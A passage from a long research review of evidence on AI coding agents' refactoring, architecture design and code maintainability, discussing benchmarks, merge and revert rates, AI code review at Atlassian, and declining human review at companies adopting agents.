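In one of Thillen and colleagues' case studies, the instruction was to "modernize type declarations" in a project written in Go. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both replaced an old type name with its newer, shorter form throughout the code, as the human had done, and satisfied 100% and 93% of the rules respectively. In another case study, the instruction was "Refactor routing system". The human had standardised the names of page routes in the web interface, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised routing on the server and GPT-5.2 removed an old function from the interface. Nothing in the instruction would have led them to the human's choice, and both scored zero.

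Other attempts would fail by any standard. When asked to update an outdated testing library in Amazon's command-line tool, GPT-5.2 added a small file that kept the old references working and left all 178 test files unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, because it imported the new library directly while the human had used the project's own helper modules. Thillen and colleagues call this penalty "a bit harsh". The under-8% score therefore includes both poor refactorings and reasonable ones that differ from the human's.

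They take several steps to limit the problem. Their rules describe patterns of code rather than exact lines, so different variable names can satisfy the same rule. They also had a model remove additive rules that enforced arbitrary choices. A human expert checked 30 of these decisions and agreed with 24, but considered 5 of the 19 rules that the model kept too restrictive. The reductive rules, which make up most of the total, are more tolerant because an agent can remove a bad pattern in many ways, but it still gets no credit for fixing a different problem.

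Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement with one human refactoring and doesn't capture all valid ones. They also can't say how high a score is realistically achievable. Giving other developers the same short instructions and scoring their patches would provide an estimate. The agents' results would be strong evidence of poor judgement if those developers scored 70%, but no evidence of it if they scored 10%.

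### Giving the agent a report on defects

Asking GPT-5.2 to plan first nearly doubled its score without any new training, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how people use agents. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg went further in *From Cosmetic to Structural* (October 2026) and gave an agent a tool that lists the defects in a file. The agent ran on Qwen3 Coder 30B, which came last on CodeTaste.

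The experiment used 24,620 solutions to programming competitions in C++, Java and Python, each a single file with tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent refactored every file twice, starting from the original each time. In the basic run, it had instructions to improve maintainability and to find the problems itself. In the guided run, it could call a tool from the company CodeScene. The tool reports the location and severity of code smells (signs of poor structure, such as an overlong function) and gives the file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. In both runs, the agent had instructions to keep going until it found no more problems.

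A refactoring counted as effective if the new program passed its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score. The table gives the share of files in the basic run, then in the guided run.

| Language | Passed the tests | CodeHealth rose | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 69.6% | 17.6% → 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% → 68.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% → 78.7% | 43.0% → 77.2% | 34.4% → 60.3% |

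For every 100 Java files, guidance produced about 21 additional effective refactorings and about 9 additional broken programs. It also used three to five times as many tokens.

The rise in CodeHealth alone would be weak evidence, because CodeHealth was both the agent's target and the measure of success, and one of the researchers works for CodeScene. Hagatulah and colleagues therefore also used a separate program to classify the edits in Java and Python. In the basic Java runs, 41% of the edits only renamed a variable, and 6% moved part of a function into a new one. With guidance, renames fell to 16% and extractions rose to 45%. The guided agent made fewer edits overall, but the number of extracted functions roughly tripled, from about 11,000 to 35,000.

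The model could already extract functions but rarely did so until a tool pointed to a specific problem. Agents also favour small, cosmetic refactorings in live projects, and better information might change that too. The guided run supports the explanation that agents lack instructions more than ability. But the tool did part of the judging by identifying what was wrong and where. This made the run closer to CodeTaste's instructed version than to its open one, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can choose the right refactoring unaided. The experiment also doesn't show whether other outside feedback would have helped as much as the defect reports.

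Some failures point to limited ability. In Java, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, because the agent split up large functions and passed data between the pieces as separate arguments. On the worst code, guided runs were also less likely than basic ones to be effective, mainly because they broke the program more often. This happened below a CodeHealth score of about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python. These thresholds are rough, particularly in Python, where only 10 files started below 6.

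Some of the failures came from lost connections to the CodeScene tool rather than bad refactoring. In 575 of the guided C++ runs, the connection failed before the agent had finished a refactoring, and Hagatulah and colleagues counted these runs as failures. They make up about 6% of the C++ runs, which is more than the 2.3-point drop in the pass rate. Only 92 Java runs failed this way, so most of the 8.6-point drop in Java is real. In the small sample of logs the researchers read, the agent seldom ran its new code, and neither prompt told it to. An instruction to compile and test the program might have prevented many of the failures.

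A program computes CodeHealth, so developers could also use the score as a training reward. The experiment didn't include a model trained this way, so it can't show whether such training would improve code structure more than a defect report does.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

Refactoring benchmarks usually start from code that people wrote, but in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) agents build programs from scratch and then extend their own code as the requirements grow. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent sees only its existing code and the new requirements, not the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The agent has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, automatic repairs and finally three more languages. An agent that writes rules for Python directly into the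 main function at the first step has to rework them later.

Besides running tests, Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. The cyclomatic complexity $C(f)$ of a function is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with each branch or loop. If $L(f)$ is its number of lines, then

$$\text{mass}(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } C(f) > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}.$$

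A program with one 100-line function of complexity 20 and ten 25-line functions of complexity 4 has an erosion of 50%, because the large function has a mass of 200 and the ten small ones have a mass of 20 each. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines in eight steps, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 open-source Python projects.

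The human projects are a useful rough standard, but they are different software. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step for agents as for people, but an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines. A better comparison would have people build the same 36 programs under the same conditions. The two measures can also differ from a maintainer's opinion, since some functions are complex for good reason.

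A prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the share of steps at which the program passed all tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with the prompt, quality declined from the first step to the last for two of the three models that Orlanski and colleagues tried, GPT-5.4 being the exception. As in the CodeScene experiment, the agents could write better-structured code when told what to avoid, though their programs were correct less often.

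Poor structure matters mainly because it makes later changes harder, and later changes can have tests. *SWE-CI* (2026) therefore grades maintainability by testing whether code still works through a series of future modifications. It covers 20 models from eight providers and reports that they struggle to maintain quality over time, especially to avoid breaking features that already worked. With enough computing power, a developer could use such delayed tests as a checkable reward for good structure.

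*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that an agent may fail at a later task in a series because the earlier code is bad or because the later task is hard. It proposes a paired comparison of what later agents achieve on the code with and without the change in question. The same problem affects *SlopCodeBench*, where the share of steps at which programs passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. That drop alone doesn't show how much harm the agents' own code did.

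### Successive models from two developers

*SlopCodeBench* includes several recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, listed here in order of release within each company. Lower erosion and verbosity are better.

| Model | Steps with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
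| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |

OpenAI's models closed more than half of their gap to the human projects on both measures of structure, while their test scores rose by five points. The Claude models got slightly worse on both measures, though with only 36 problems the change in erosion could be chance. If checkable rewards improved only what tests measure, OpenAI's models should not have improved so much in structure. OpenAI may have rewarded concise code directly, since a program can measure it, or the improvement may have come with general ability. General ability alone is a less convincing explanation because the Claude models did not show the same improvement.

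Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* reports more favourable results for the Claude models. Each of its 70 tasks describes a refactoring in a few sentences. The agent's patch has to pass the tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 then checks it against a rubric written by experts, with criteria such as removing the old copy of any code the agent moved. On a sample of 30 tasks, the share that met both requirements rose from under 20% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% with Claude Opus 4.7 eight months later. Both the test and the rubric scores improved with every version.

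As of June 2026, the scores on all 70 tasks rise less steadily from model to model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.6%, Opus 4.7 48.6%, Opus 4.8 46.7% and Claude Fable 5 54.8%, each with a margin of about seven points. Progress was still slower than on the test-graded SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose by 57 points over roughly the same period. But a refactoring patch must satisfy two graders, and Scale AI's refactorings are about twice as long as the changes in SWE-bench Pro, so a difference in difficulty could explain the slower rise.

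When Scale AI ran different models in the same simple scaffold, their test pass rates all fell between 65% and 75%, while their rubric pass rates ranged from below 35% to 55%. Stronger models therefore stood out mostly on the rubrics, which cover what the tests don't. The rubrics measure thoroughness more than taste. Scale AI found that the most common failures were incomplete changes, such as forgetting to update some of the places that use a function. The rubrics can be narrow. One task's prompt asks for "a dedicated utility function", but its rubric requires a specific name and file. Scale AI has independent experts look for rubrics that follow the original solution too closely, but an agent could still lose a point for a reasonable alternative.

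Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6 at refactoring on request, but the code it wrote in *SlopCodeBench* was no less eroded and slightly more verbose. A prompt might be enough to make it write better-structured code, but Orlanski and colleagues report prompt trials only for OpenAI's models.

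## Architecture and design decisions

An architecture decision determines how the main parts of a system divide the work and exchange data. The rest of the code comes to depend on that choice, so reversing it usually takes far more effort than undoing a poor refactoring. Repair benchmarks such as SWE-bench rarely involve such decisions, because the agent starts from a codebase that already has an architecture.

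### One decision and its trade-offs

Some teams write down their choices in architecture decision records, short documents that give the context, the decision and its expected consequences. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a record from September 2021 for TTA Hub, a web application of the US Office of Head Start. The team wanted to let outside systems read the application's data and considered two ways to do so.

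The developers chose to build a separate API for outside partners rather than open up the internal API, which the application's own screens use to request data. The internal API already existed and was well documented, but it closely followed the needs of the screens and identified users through browser cookies. A separate API could stay stable while the screens changed and could have its own login method, but the developers would have to update both APIs whenever the underlying data changed.

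On the first day, a single shared API and separate internal and partner APIs could have returned the same data and passed the same tests. Suppose the team redesigns a screen eight months later and changes the internal API to suit it. This could break every partner's program if they share that API, but wouldn't affect partners who have a separate one. If the screens never change, though, the second API has only created extra work. Whether the decision was good depends on later events, so it is hard to reward during training. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *ArchBench* that architectural flaws, unlike ordinary bugs, "compound quietly" until they take up most of a team's effort.

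### Multiple-choice questions about architecture

One way to avoid this delay is to test what a model knows about architecture. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) does this with 2,154 four-option questions. A program compares the model's pick with a recorded answer, as in the manager half of SWE-Lancer. Each of the three researchers wrote questions, which the other two had to approve. The eight categories include design patterns (standard solutions to recurring problems in code) and quality attributes (properties such as security and availability).

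One question describes a financial system that stores every transaction as an event and builds a searchable database from the events. Rebuilding the database after a disaster takes 14 hours, but the business allows only two and wants to keep the exact transaction history. The correct answer is to save regular snapshots and rebuild separate parts in parallel. One of the wrong options removes events older than 30 days from the main store, so a model can rule it out just by reading the requirements. The TTA Hub team couldn't rule out either of its options this way because both met the basic need, so it had to weigh their disadvantages.

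Santilli and colleagues tested 11 models, limiting answers to between 10 and 16 tokens so the models could not write out their reasoning first. Accuracy ranged from 91.0% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 94.0% for GPT-5.4 without example questions in the prompt, and from 89.3% to 94.2% with five examples. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance.

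Accuracy was lowest on Architectural Solutions, the category covering how design choices affect a system. It averaged 89.5%, compared with 98.2% on quality attributes, and fell as the questions got longer. Santilli and colleagues suggest that longer questions make more of the wrong options plausible.

The answer key may also be part of the problem. The percentages imply that every model answered between 69 and 72 of the 82 longest questions in this category correctly, although the models differ greatly in size and price. Such similar scores would be expected if most of the models missed the same ten or so questions, either because they all lack the same knowledge or because the recorded answers are debatable. Santilli and colleagues' results don't show how much the errors overlap.

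SAKE shows that models know textbook architecture well. It describes itself as a "necessary first filter" and does not claim to measure decisions about a real system.

### Designs generated from requirements

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2ABench, a benchmark that comes closer to real design work. The model reads a specification of what a system must do and produces an architecture diagram as text that a program can render. The benchmark has 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub, each with a human-made reference diagram.

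Li and colleagues argue that architecture has "no single executable oracle" because the same requirements can lead to several reasonable designs. They therefore grade each diagram in three stages. A program first checks that it can draw the diagram and read its parts. The program then compares the diagram's components and relations with those in the reference, using a model to match components that have different names. Finally, a model judge rates the design from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the evidence, architectural rationality, traceability to the requirements, and readability.

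GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder each ran with a direct prompt and in three agent frameworks. The table compares two of the direct runs with the run that matched the most relations, which used the OpenHands agent framework.

| Measure | GPT-5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid diagrams | 90% | 97% | 54% |
| Reference components covered | 79% | 85% | 79% |
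| F1 for relations | 7.9% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Completeness | 3.87 | 3.68 | 2.97 |
| Faithfulness | 2.72 | 2.47 | 2.14 |
| Rationality | 3.39 | 3.20 | 2.84 |
| Traceability | 2.57 | 2.38 | 1.86 |
| Readability | 3.89 | 3.76 | 3.95 |

The models found most of the components but matched very few of the relations between them, and no configuration had an F1 for relations above 17.6%. Li and colleagues checked 233 of the missing relations by hand and found that 28% could not be derived from the specification. Removing relations that did not follow directly from the specification raised the overall F1 only to about 11%.

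The low F1 also reflects the many relations the models added. The average reference has about 12 relations. The average valid diagram missed between 9 and 10 of them and added about 27 that the reference did not contain. Li and colleagues call these additions hallucinations, but they report a manual check only for the missing relations. If some of the additions are reasonable, the F1 understates the quality of the diagrams, as happens with incomplete references in code review.

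The model judge's ratings avoid this problem and produce a different ranking. Qwen3-Coder with OpenHands matched the most relations, but the judge rated it below GPT-5 on everything except readability. Across all runs, the diagrams covered nearly 70% of the requirements, but only 49% of the architecturally significant ones in the course projects and 58% in the GitHub projects. Li and colleagues illustrate this failure with an ordering system that must handle failed payment calls, where a weak design adds the label "reliability" instead of a mechanism such as a timeout and a retry.

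The judge is only moderately reliable. Three people rated 272 of the diagrams, and 73% of the judge's scores were within one point of theirs. That is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that gave every diagram a 3 would meet it whenever people chose 2, 3 or 4. Li and colleagues also don't report how the judge would rate the human reference diagrams, so it is unclear how far a rationality score of 3.39 falls below a competent architect's. METR set a baseline of this kind by having maintainers review golden patches.

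### Diagrams of existing systems

*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) found that models did badly at describing the architecture of existing software, even though this should be easier than inventing a new one. The researchers gave the models summaries of the code in 340 open-source projects and collected 4,137 diagrams. The study appeared in March 2026 but used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, all from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

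Two researchers rated the diagrams for 22 of the projects without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 91% of the diagrams from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to be inaccurate. The share was 47% for a single prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for ArchView, an agent the researchers had built for the task. Claude Code tended to draw individual pieces of code where the human diagrams showed the main parts of the system.

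All three methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so differences in training can't explain the gap between them. Claude Code's failure therefore doesn't show that coding skill fails to carry over to architecture, even though Sathvika and colleagues chose it partly for its high scores on SWE-bench. All three methods also received the purpose of the diagram, but only ArchView's prompt specified how detailed it should be. Claude Code's diagrams tended to be too detailed, so a similar instruction might have helped it. But the single prompt also lacked that instruction and still did much better, so the missing instruction can't fully explain Claude Code's failure.

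Even ArchView's diagrams were far from good. Sathvika and colleagues report a 78% success rate for clarity, but that counts diagrams that only partly met expectations as successes. The model judge rated just 2.5% as fully meeting expectations. It also rated 85% as failures on completeness, though the researchers found it too strict in about a quarter of cases.

### Written decisions since 2024

Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?*, gave models the context from 95 decision records, asked them to write the decisions, and compared the results with the real ones. They concluded that GPT-4's decisions were relevant and accurate but fell short of human level.

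The researchers relied on measures of text similarity, which are a poor guide to the quality of a decision. In one of their examples, a team needs to decide whether to use Python for a project involving data analysis, machine learning and web development, and the recorded decision is to use it. The opposite answer, "We have decided not to use Python", would share nearly all its words with the correct one. GPT-4 scored 0.849 out of 1 on one such measure, BERTScore, according to *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), but the score doesn't measure whether an architect would have followed GPT-4's advice.

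In their 2025 study, Dhar and colleagues fine-tuned models on past decision records and gave them similar examples in the prompt. On a set of 4,344 records, this brought the models' text closer to what people had written. But the researchers and outside architects who compared the results did not consistently prefer any one method, so the closer match did not clearly mean better decisions. Dhar and colleagues suggest that practitioners may value a fuller rationale more than similarity to the real record.

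*Context Matters* (Gupta and Feitosa, 2026) used architecture decision records from 750 repositories and found that models generated records much closer to the real ones when given earlier records from the same project. Three to five recent records were usually enough. Some of the gain may come from copying a project's format and vocabulary, but earlier records also contain decisions that limit later ones. A model that isn't shown a team's earlier choice of database can easily recommend a different one.

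Researchers have begun to supplement similarity scores with human judgment. Karan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, note that automatic metrics can't distinguish architectural reasoning from reworded implementation details, so they also checked by hand whether each output described a decision at the right level and explained the reason for it. The reason matters because architecture consists largely of trade-offs. *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025) found that a model could make reasonable design decisions when working closely with a person, but the model was not explicitly asked to analyse trade-offs.

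### What practitioners report

*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports a survey of 65 practitioners. The researchers sent the questionnaire to 1,130 people in June 2025, so the answers come from a small, self-selected group and describe models that developers have since replaced.

The respondents used models more for advice than to design architectures. The most common benefit, mentioned by 25, was that models are better than search engines for finding design knowledge. Another 22 valued early warnings about design flaws. When asked what kinds of design problem models could handle, 46 chose detailed, class-level design and 31 chose architecture.

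Their most common complaints were excessively long answers (32 people) and code that would not run (28). Only eight mentioned the models' dependence on context, but all eight had more than five years of experience. One warned that too little context could make the output "completely unusable". Experienced developers may notice this problem more because they know what context the model lacks, or because they ask harder questions.

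Wang and colleagues also analysed 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Architecture tasks took a median of 11 rounds, compared with two for questions about design patterns. A developer may need many rounds to explain a system, so the longer conversations don't necessarily mean that ChatGPT did worse. They do show how much information passes between the developer and the model in these tasks, whereas most architecture benchmarks allow only one exchange.

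### Why the rate of progress is unknown

Few architecture tests have scored both older and newer models, so there is little evidence on whether models have stopped improving at architecture. SAKE compares models of different sizes at about the same time, and its scores are already so high that later models have little room to improve. R2ABench tests one model from each of four developers. Its judge rated GPT-5 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out six months later, but the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is also an OpenAI model and may favour GPT-5.

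The 2024 study of design decisions included successive OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. These models came out before OpenAI's reasoning models and before most of the rise in SWE-bench scores, so the study can't show whether architecture lagged behind during that rise. Comparing its GPT-4 results with the 2026 results can't establish a trend either, because the tasks and graders changed along with the models.

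If the claim about rewards is right, progress on architecture should be slow, but these studies neither support nor contradict this. The models tested on R2ABench had trouble reproducing human designs, but an older model might have done much worse.

ArchBench could eventually provide a series of scores over time. Adnan and colleagues have brought five tasks from earlier research together on one platform and plan to test new models regularly. So far, two of the tasks have fully automated grading, and the leaderboard shows the original studies' results for the other three. The tasks include writing decision records, linking design documents to code, and generating small services. ArchBench scores them by text similarity, correct links or passing tests, and Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may miss design quality. A rising score on the decision records could simply mean that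 models had learned to write more like the people who wrote the originals.

Rerunning R2ABench on newer models would be more informative, and its data files are public. Researchers would have to use the same judge throughout, since changing the judge can move scores as much as changing the model. They would also need ratings of the human reference diagrams to show how much room for improvement remained.

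## What happens to agents' code in working repositories

Public records of agents' code include only the tasks developers chose to give agents and the attempts they decided to submit, whereas benchmark researchers choose the tasks and grade every attempt. The records are still useful because they show what projects did with agents' code under their own standards, on a far larger scale than METR's four maintainers could review.

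### Merge, revision and revert rates

Researchers calculate three rates from these records. The merge rate here reflects projects' real decisions. The revision rate is the share of merged pull requests that somebody changed between submission and merging. The revert rate is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change.

These rates only partly reflect people's judgement of the code. Many projects run automatic checks on every pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and reports that the unmerged ones were larger and tended to fail more of these checks, so the merge rate is partly a test-graded measure. Rejections can also have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a visible failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected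 for workflow reasons, and 33.1% had no recorded reason.

Selection is a bigger problem. If developers submit a share $s$ of an agent's attempts and projects merge a share $m$ of those, then

$$\text{share of attempts that end in a merge} = s \times m,$$

but the public record contains only $m$. Suppose a developer asks an older agent for 100 changes, discards 60 and submits 40, of which the project merges 34. With a newer agent, the developer submits 80 and the project merges 68. The merge rate is 85% both times, although twice as many attempts were good enough to merge. Selection can also hide progress in another way. Developers who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks or check its work less before submitting it, and the merge rate can then fall while the agent improves.

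The merge rate also depends on which project receives the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code. Projects new to an agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while projects that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. The Copilot fixes that projects accepted without comment were similar in size and description to those rejected without comment, but the accepted ones went to projects that merged more agent pull requests in general. A merge rate could therefore rise just because more pull requests went to projects that readily accept them.

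### Claude Code's pull requests and the 45.1% figure

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled for some of this selection in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched GitHub for pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code" from the tool's first two months, February to April 2025, and matched them with unlabelled pull requests that the same people had opened in the same projects. This left 567 pull requests in each group, from 157 projects.

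| Measure | With Claude Code | Same authors, without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged ones accepted without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |

Later papers often cite the remainder from the second row, the 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that needed revision. Hagatulah and colleagues take it as a sign that agents struggle to finish a structural design and follow project standards without explicit guidance. But 41.5% of the comparison pull requests also needed revision. The 3.6-point difference is about the size of its standard error, and Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference in how much work the revisions took.

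In this study, a pull request counts as revised if it has more than one commit. The later commits may not be a person's corrections, since the developer may have asked Claude Code to make them or submitted the work in stages. Bug fixes were the most common type of revision (47.7%), followed by documentation (29.0%), refactoring (27.1%) and style (23.4%). Many revisions therefore corrected the code's behaviour, and better tests might have caught those problems.

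The gap in merge rates is clearer, at 7.2 points, or more than three times its standard error. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections came from the project's circumstances rather than faults in the code. They identified a technical fault in only 4 of the 92 rejected pull requests, but 59 had no explanation, so many more could have had technical faults. The tasks also differed, since the Claude Code pull requests were more likely to involve refactoring or tests. A median merge time of about an hour leaves little time for outside review. Many authors were probably merging their own work, in which case the merge rate reflects their own satisfaction more than a maintainer's standards.

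### Agents' refactorings in Java projects

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects. They ran a program that recognises 103 kinds of refactoring by comparing the code before and after each commit. It found 51,412 refactorings, and the results below cover the 32,611 in commits whose messages announced a refactoring. The figures for human developers come from an earlier study of other projects.

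| Level | What changes | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only what other code sees, such as a method's name | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Both that and the code inside, as when part of a method becomes a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside, such as a local variable's name | 27.6% | 24.4% |

Hagatulah and colleagues cite this study as evidence that superficial edits dominate agents' refactoring. These figures show only a slight difference between agents and people, but the levels are a poor guide to how deep a change goes, because renaming a method counts as high-level. The individual operations are more informative, and they suggest that agents rename more. Renaming variables, parameters, attributes and methods makes up 22% of the agents' refactorings, while the published lists of common operations imply at most 15% for people. But structural improvements such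 as moving part of a method into a new one are uncommon in working projects for both groups. That operation accounts for 3.0% of the agents' refactorings and no more than 3.5% of people's.

The agents' refactorings had little effect on measured quality, and the median change in the number of code smells was zero. Medium-level refactorings helped most, shrinking the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines and making them slightly less complex. Horikawa and colleagues warn that splitting a class moves some of its complexity into new classes, so the whole project may be no simpler. People don't reliably do better. In a study of human refactoring that Horikawa and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of refactorings removed code smells and over 30% introduced new ones.

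Agents and developers differ more in their stated reasons for refactoring. Only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits aimed to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% of the reasons in an older survey of Microsoft developers. This fits CodeTaste's finding that agents do much better when someone tells them what to refactor. However, a model inferred the agents' purposes from commit messages and similar information, while the developers described their own. Developers may also keep design work for themselves and give agents the tidying up. In addition, 94.3% of the pull requests in the sample came from one product, OpenAI's Codex.

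### How often developers act on an AI reviewer's comments

Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, uses an AI reviewer called RovoDev on its own code. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a year of its use across more than 1,900 repositories, where it posted over 54,000 comments. Nearly all the researchers work for Atlassian.

The study's main measure is the code resolution rate, the share of comments after which the developer changes the lines in question and resolves the issue in the next commit. In the most recent week of data, in July 2025, developers resolved 38.70% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. RovoDev comes much closer to human reviewers on this measure than on offline benchmarks. On Atlassian's internal benchmark, it made a comment that matched a human reviewer's in place and meaning on only 7% of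 pull requests. Developers evidently act on many comments that no human reviewer would have made.

But the comparison favours RovoDev, because developers see only a selection of its comments. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the comments, and a second model removes those that don't fit the code. A third model, trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments labelled by whether developers had resolved them, then removes those that developers are unlikely to act on. Atlassian says it optimises this selection for the code resolution rate, the same measure it uses to judge success. Human reviewers' comments aren't filtered this way, and they can include questions and praise that require no change to the code.

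The filter's training labels come from developers' everyday decisions about review comments, and a program can collect them automatically from the next commit. Atlassian used these labels to train the filter, not the model that writes the comments.

Resolution rates favour some kinds of comment over others. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolve between 36% and 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but are less likely to resolve design comments in the same pull request, since these often require broader changes or more discussion. A good design comment that leads to a redesign a month later counts as a failure. A reviewer selected for its resolution rate would therefore comment less on design, even if its design comments were sound.

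Pull requests with RovoDev comments also had fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 compared with 4.45 for those without. RovoDev may have saved reviewers from making the same points, or reviewers may have looked less closely once a machine had commented. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the difference as a lighter workload for reviewers, but their data fit either explanation.

### A firm that doubled its output

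He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers each opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Under their strictest controls for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the AI tools.

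The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. If the code had got much worse, one might expect projects to reject and revert much more of it.

But over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, the number that people commented on still rose by a factor of about 1.7. The number merged or closed without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled.

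Review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. Bigger changes or cleaner code could also lower this figure, so carelessness may not explain the whole drop. People still formally reviewed about 80% of non-AI pull requests, the same share as before, but left fewer comments per line.

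Laxer review can raise the merge rate without any change in the code. Suppose 80% of pull requests with review comments are merged, compared with 98% of those without. If the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%, the merge rate would rise by about three points. At He and colleagues' company the merge rate fell instead. The code may have become somewhat worse, or agents may have made pull requests so easy to produce that developers opened more of them and abandoned those that didn't work out. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were merged about as often as the others. This makes it less likely that AI greatly reduced quality, though reviewers had become more lenient with both kinds.

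Easier tasks don't seem to explain the steady rates. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. But the increase from AI was concentrated in repositories created since 2022 and was small and uncertain in older ones. Agents may have done most of their additional work where the code was easiest to change.

The revert rate is some evidence that correctness held up, since it doesn't depend on what a reviewer thought before merging. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository over the next two weeks than to open a new feature, although this check misses fixes by anyone else. But developers mostly revert changes that visibly break something. They are unlikely to revert a working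 feature because it duplicates code or makes the next change harder, so the revert rate captures almost none of the qualities that tests miss. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data can rule out a sudden drop in quality better than a gradual loss of maintainability.

### Acceptance rates over time

If agents had improved at judged work as much as their test scores rose, successive versions of an agent should have had their pull requests accepted more often on comparable tasks. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*. From 33,596 agent pull requests, they kept 7,156 that had closed and that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on, then fitted a trend to each agent's weekly acceptance rate.

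Only Devin, an agent from Cognition, improved steadily. Its acceptance rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% in December 2024 to 80% in July 2025. The other agents' rates stayed roughly flat, but this is weak evidence that they had stopped improving, because the data cover Codex, Copilot and Cursor for only 11 to 13 weeks and include just 139 pull requests from Claude Code.

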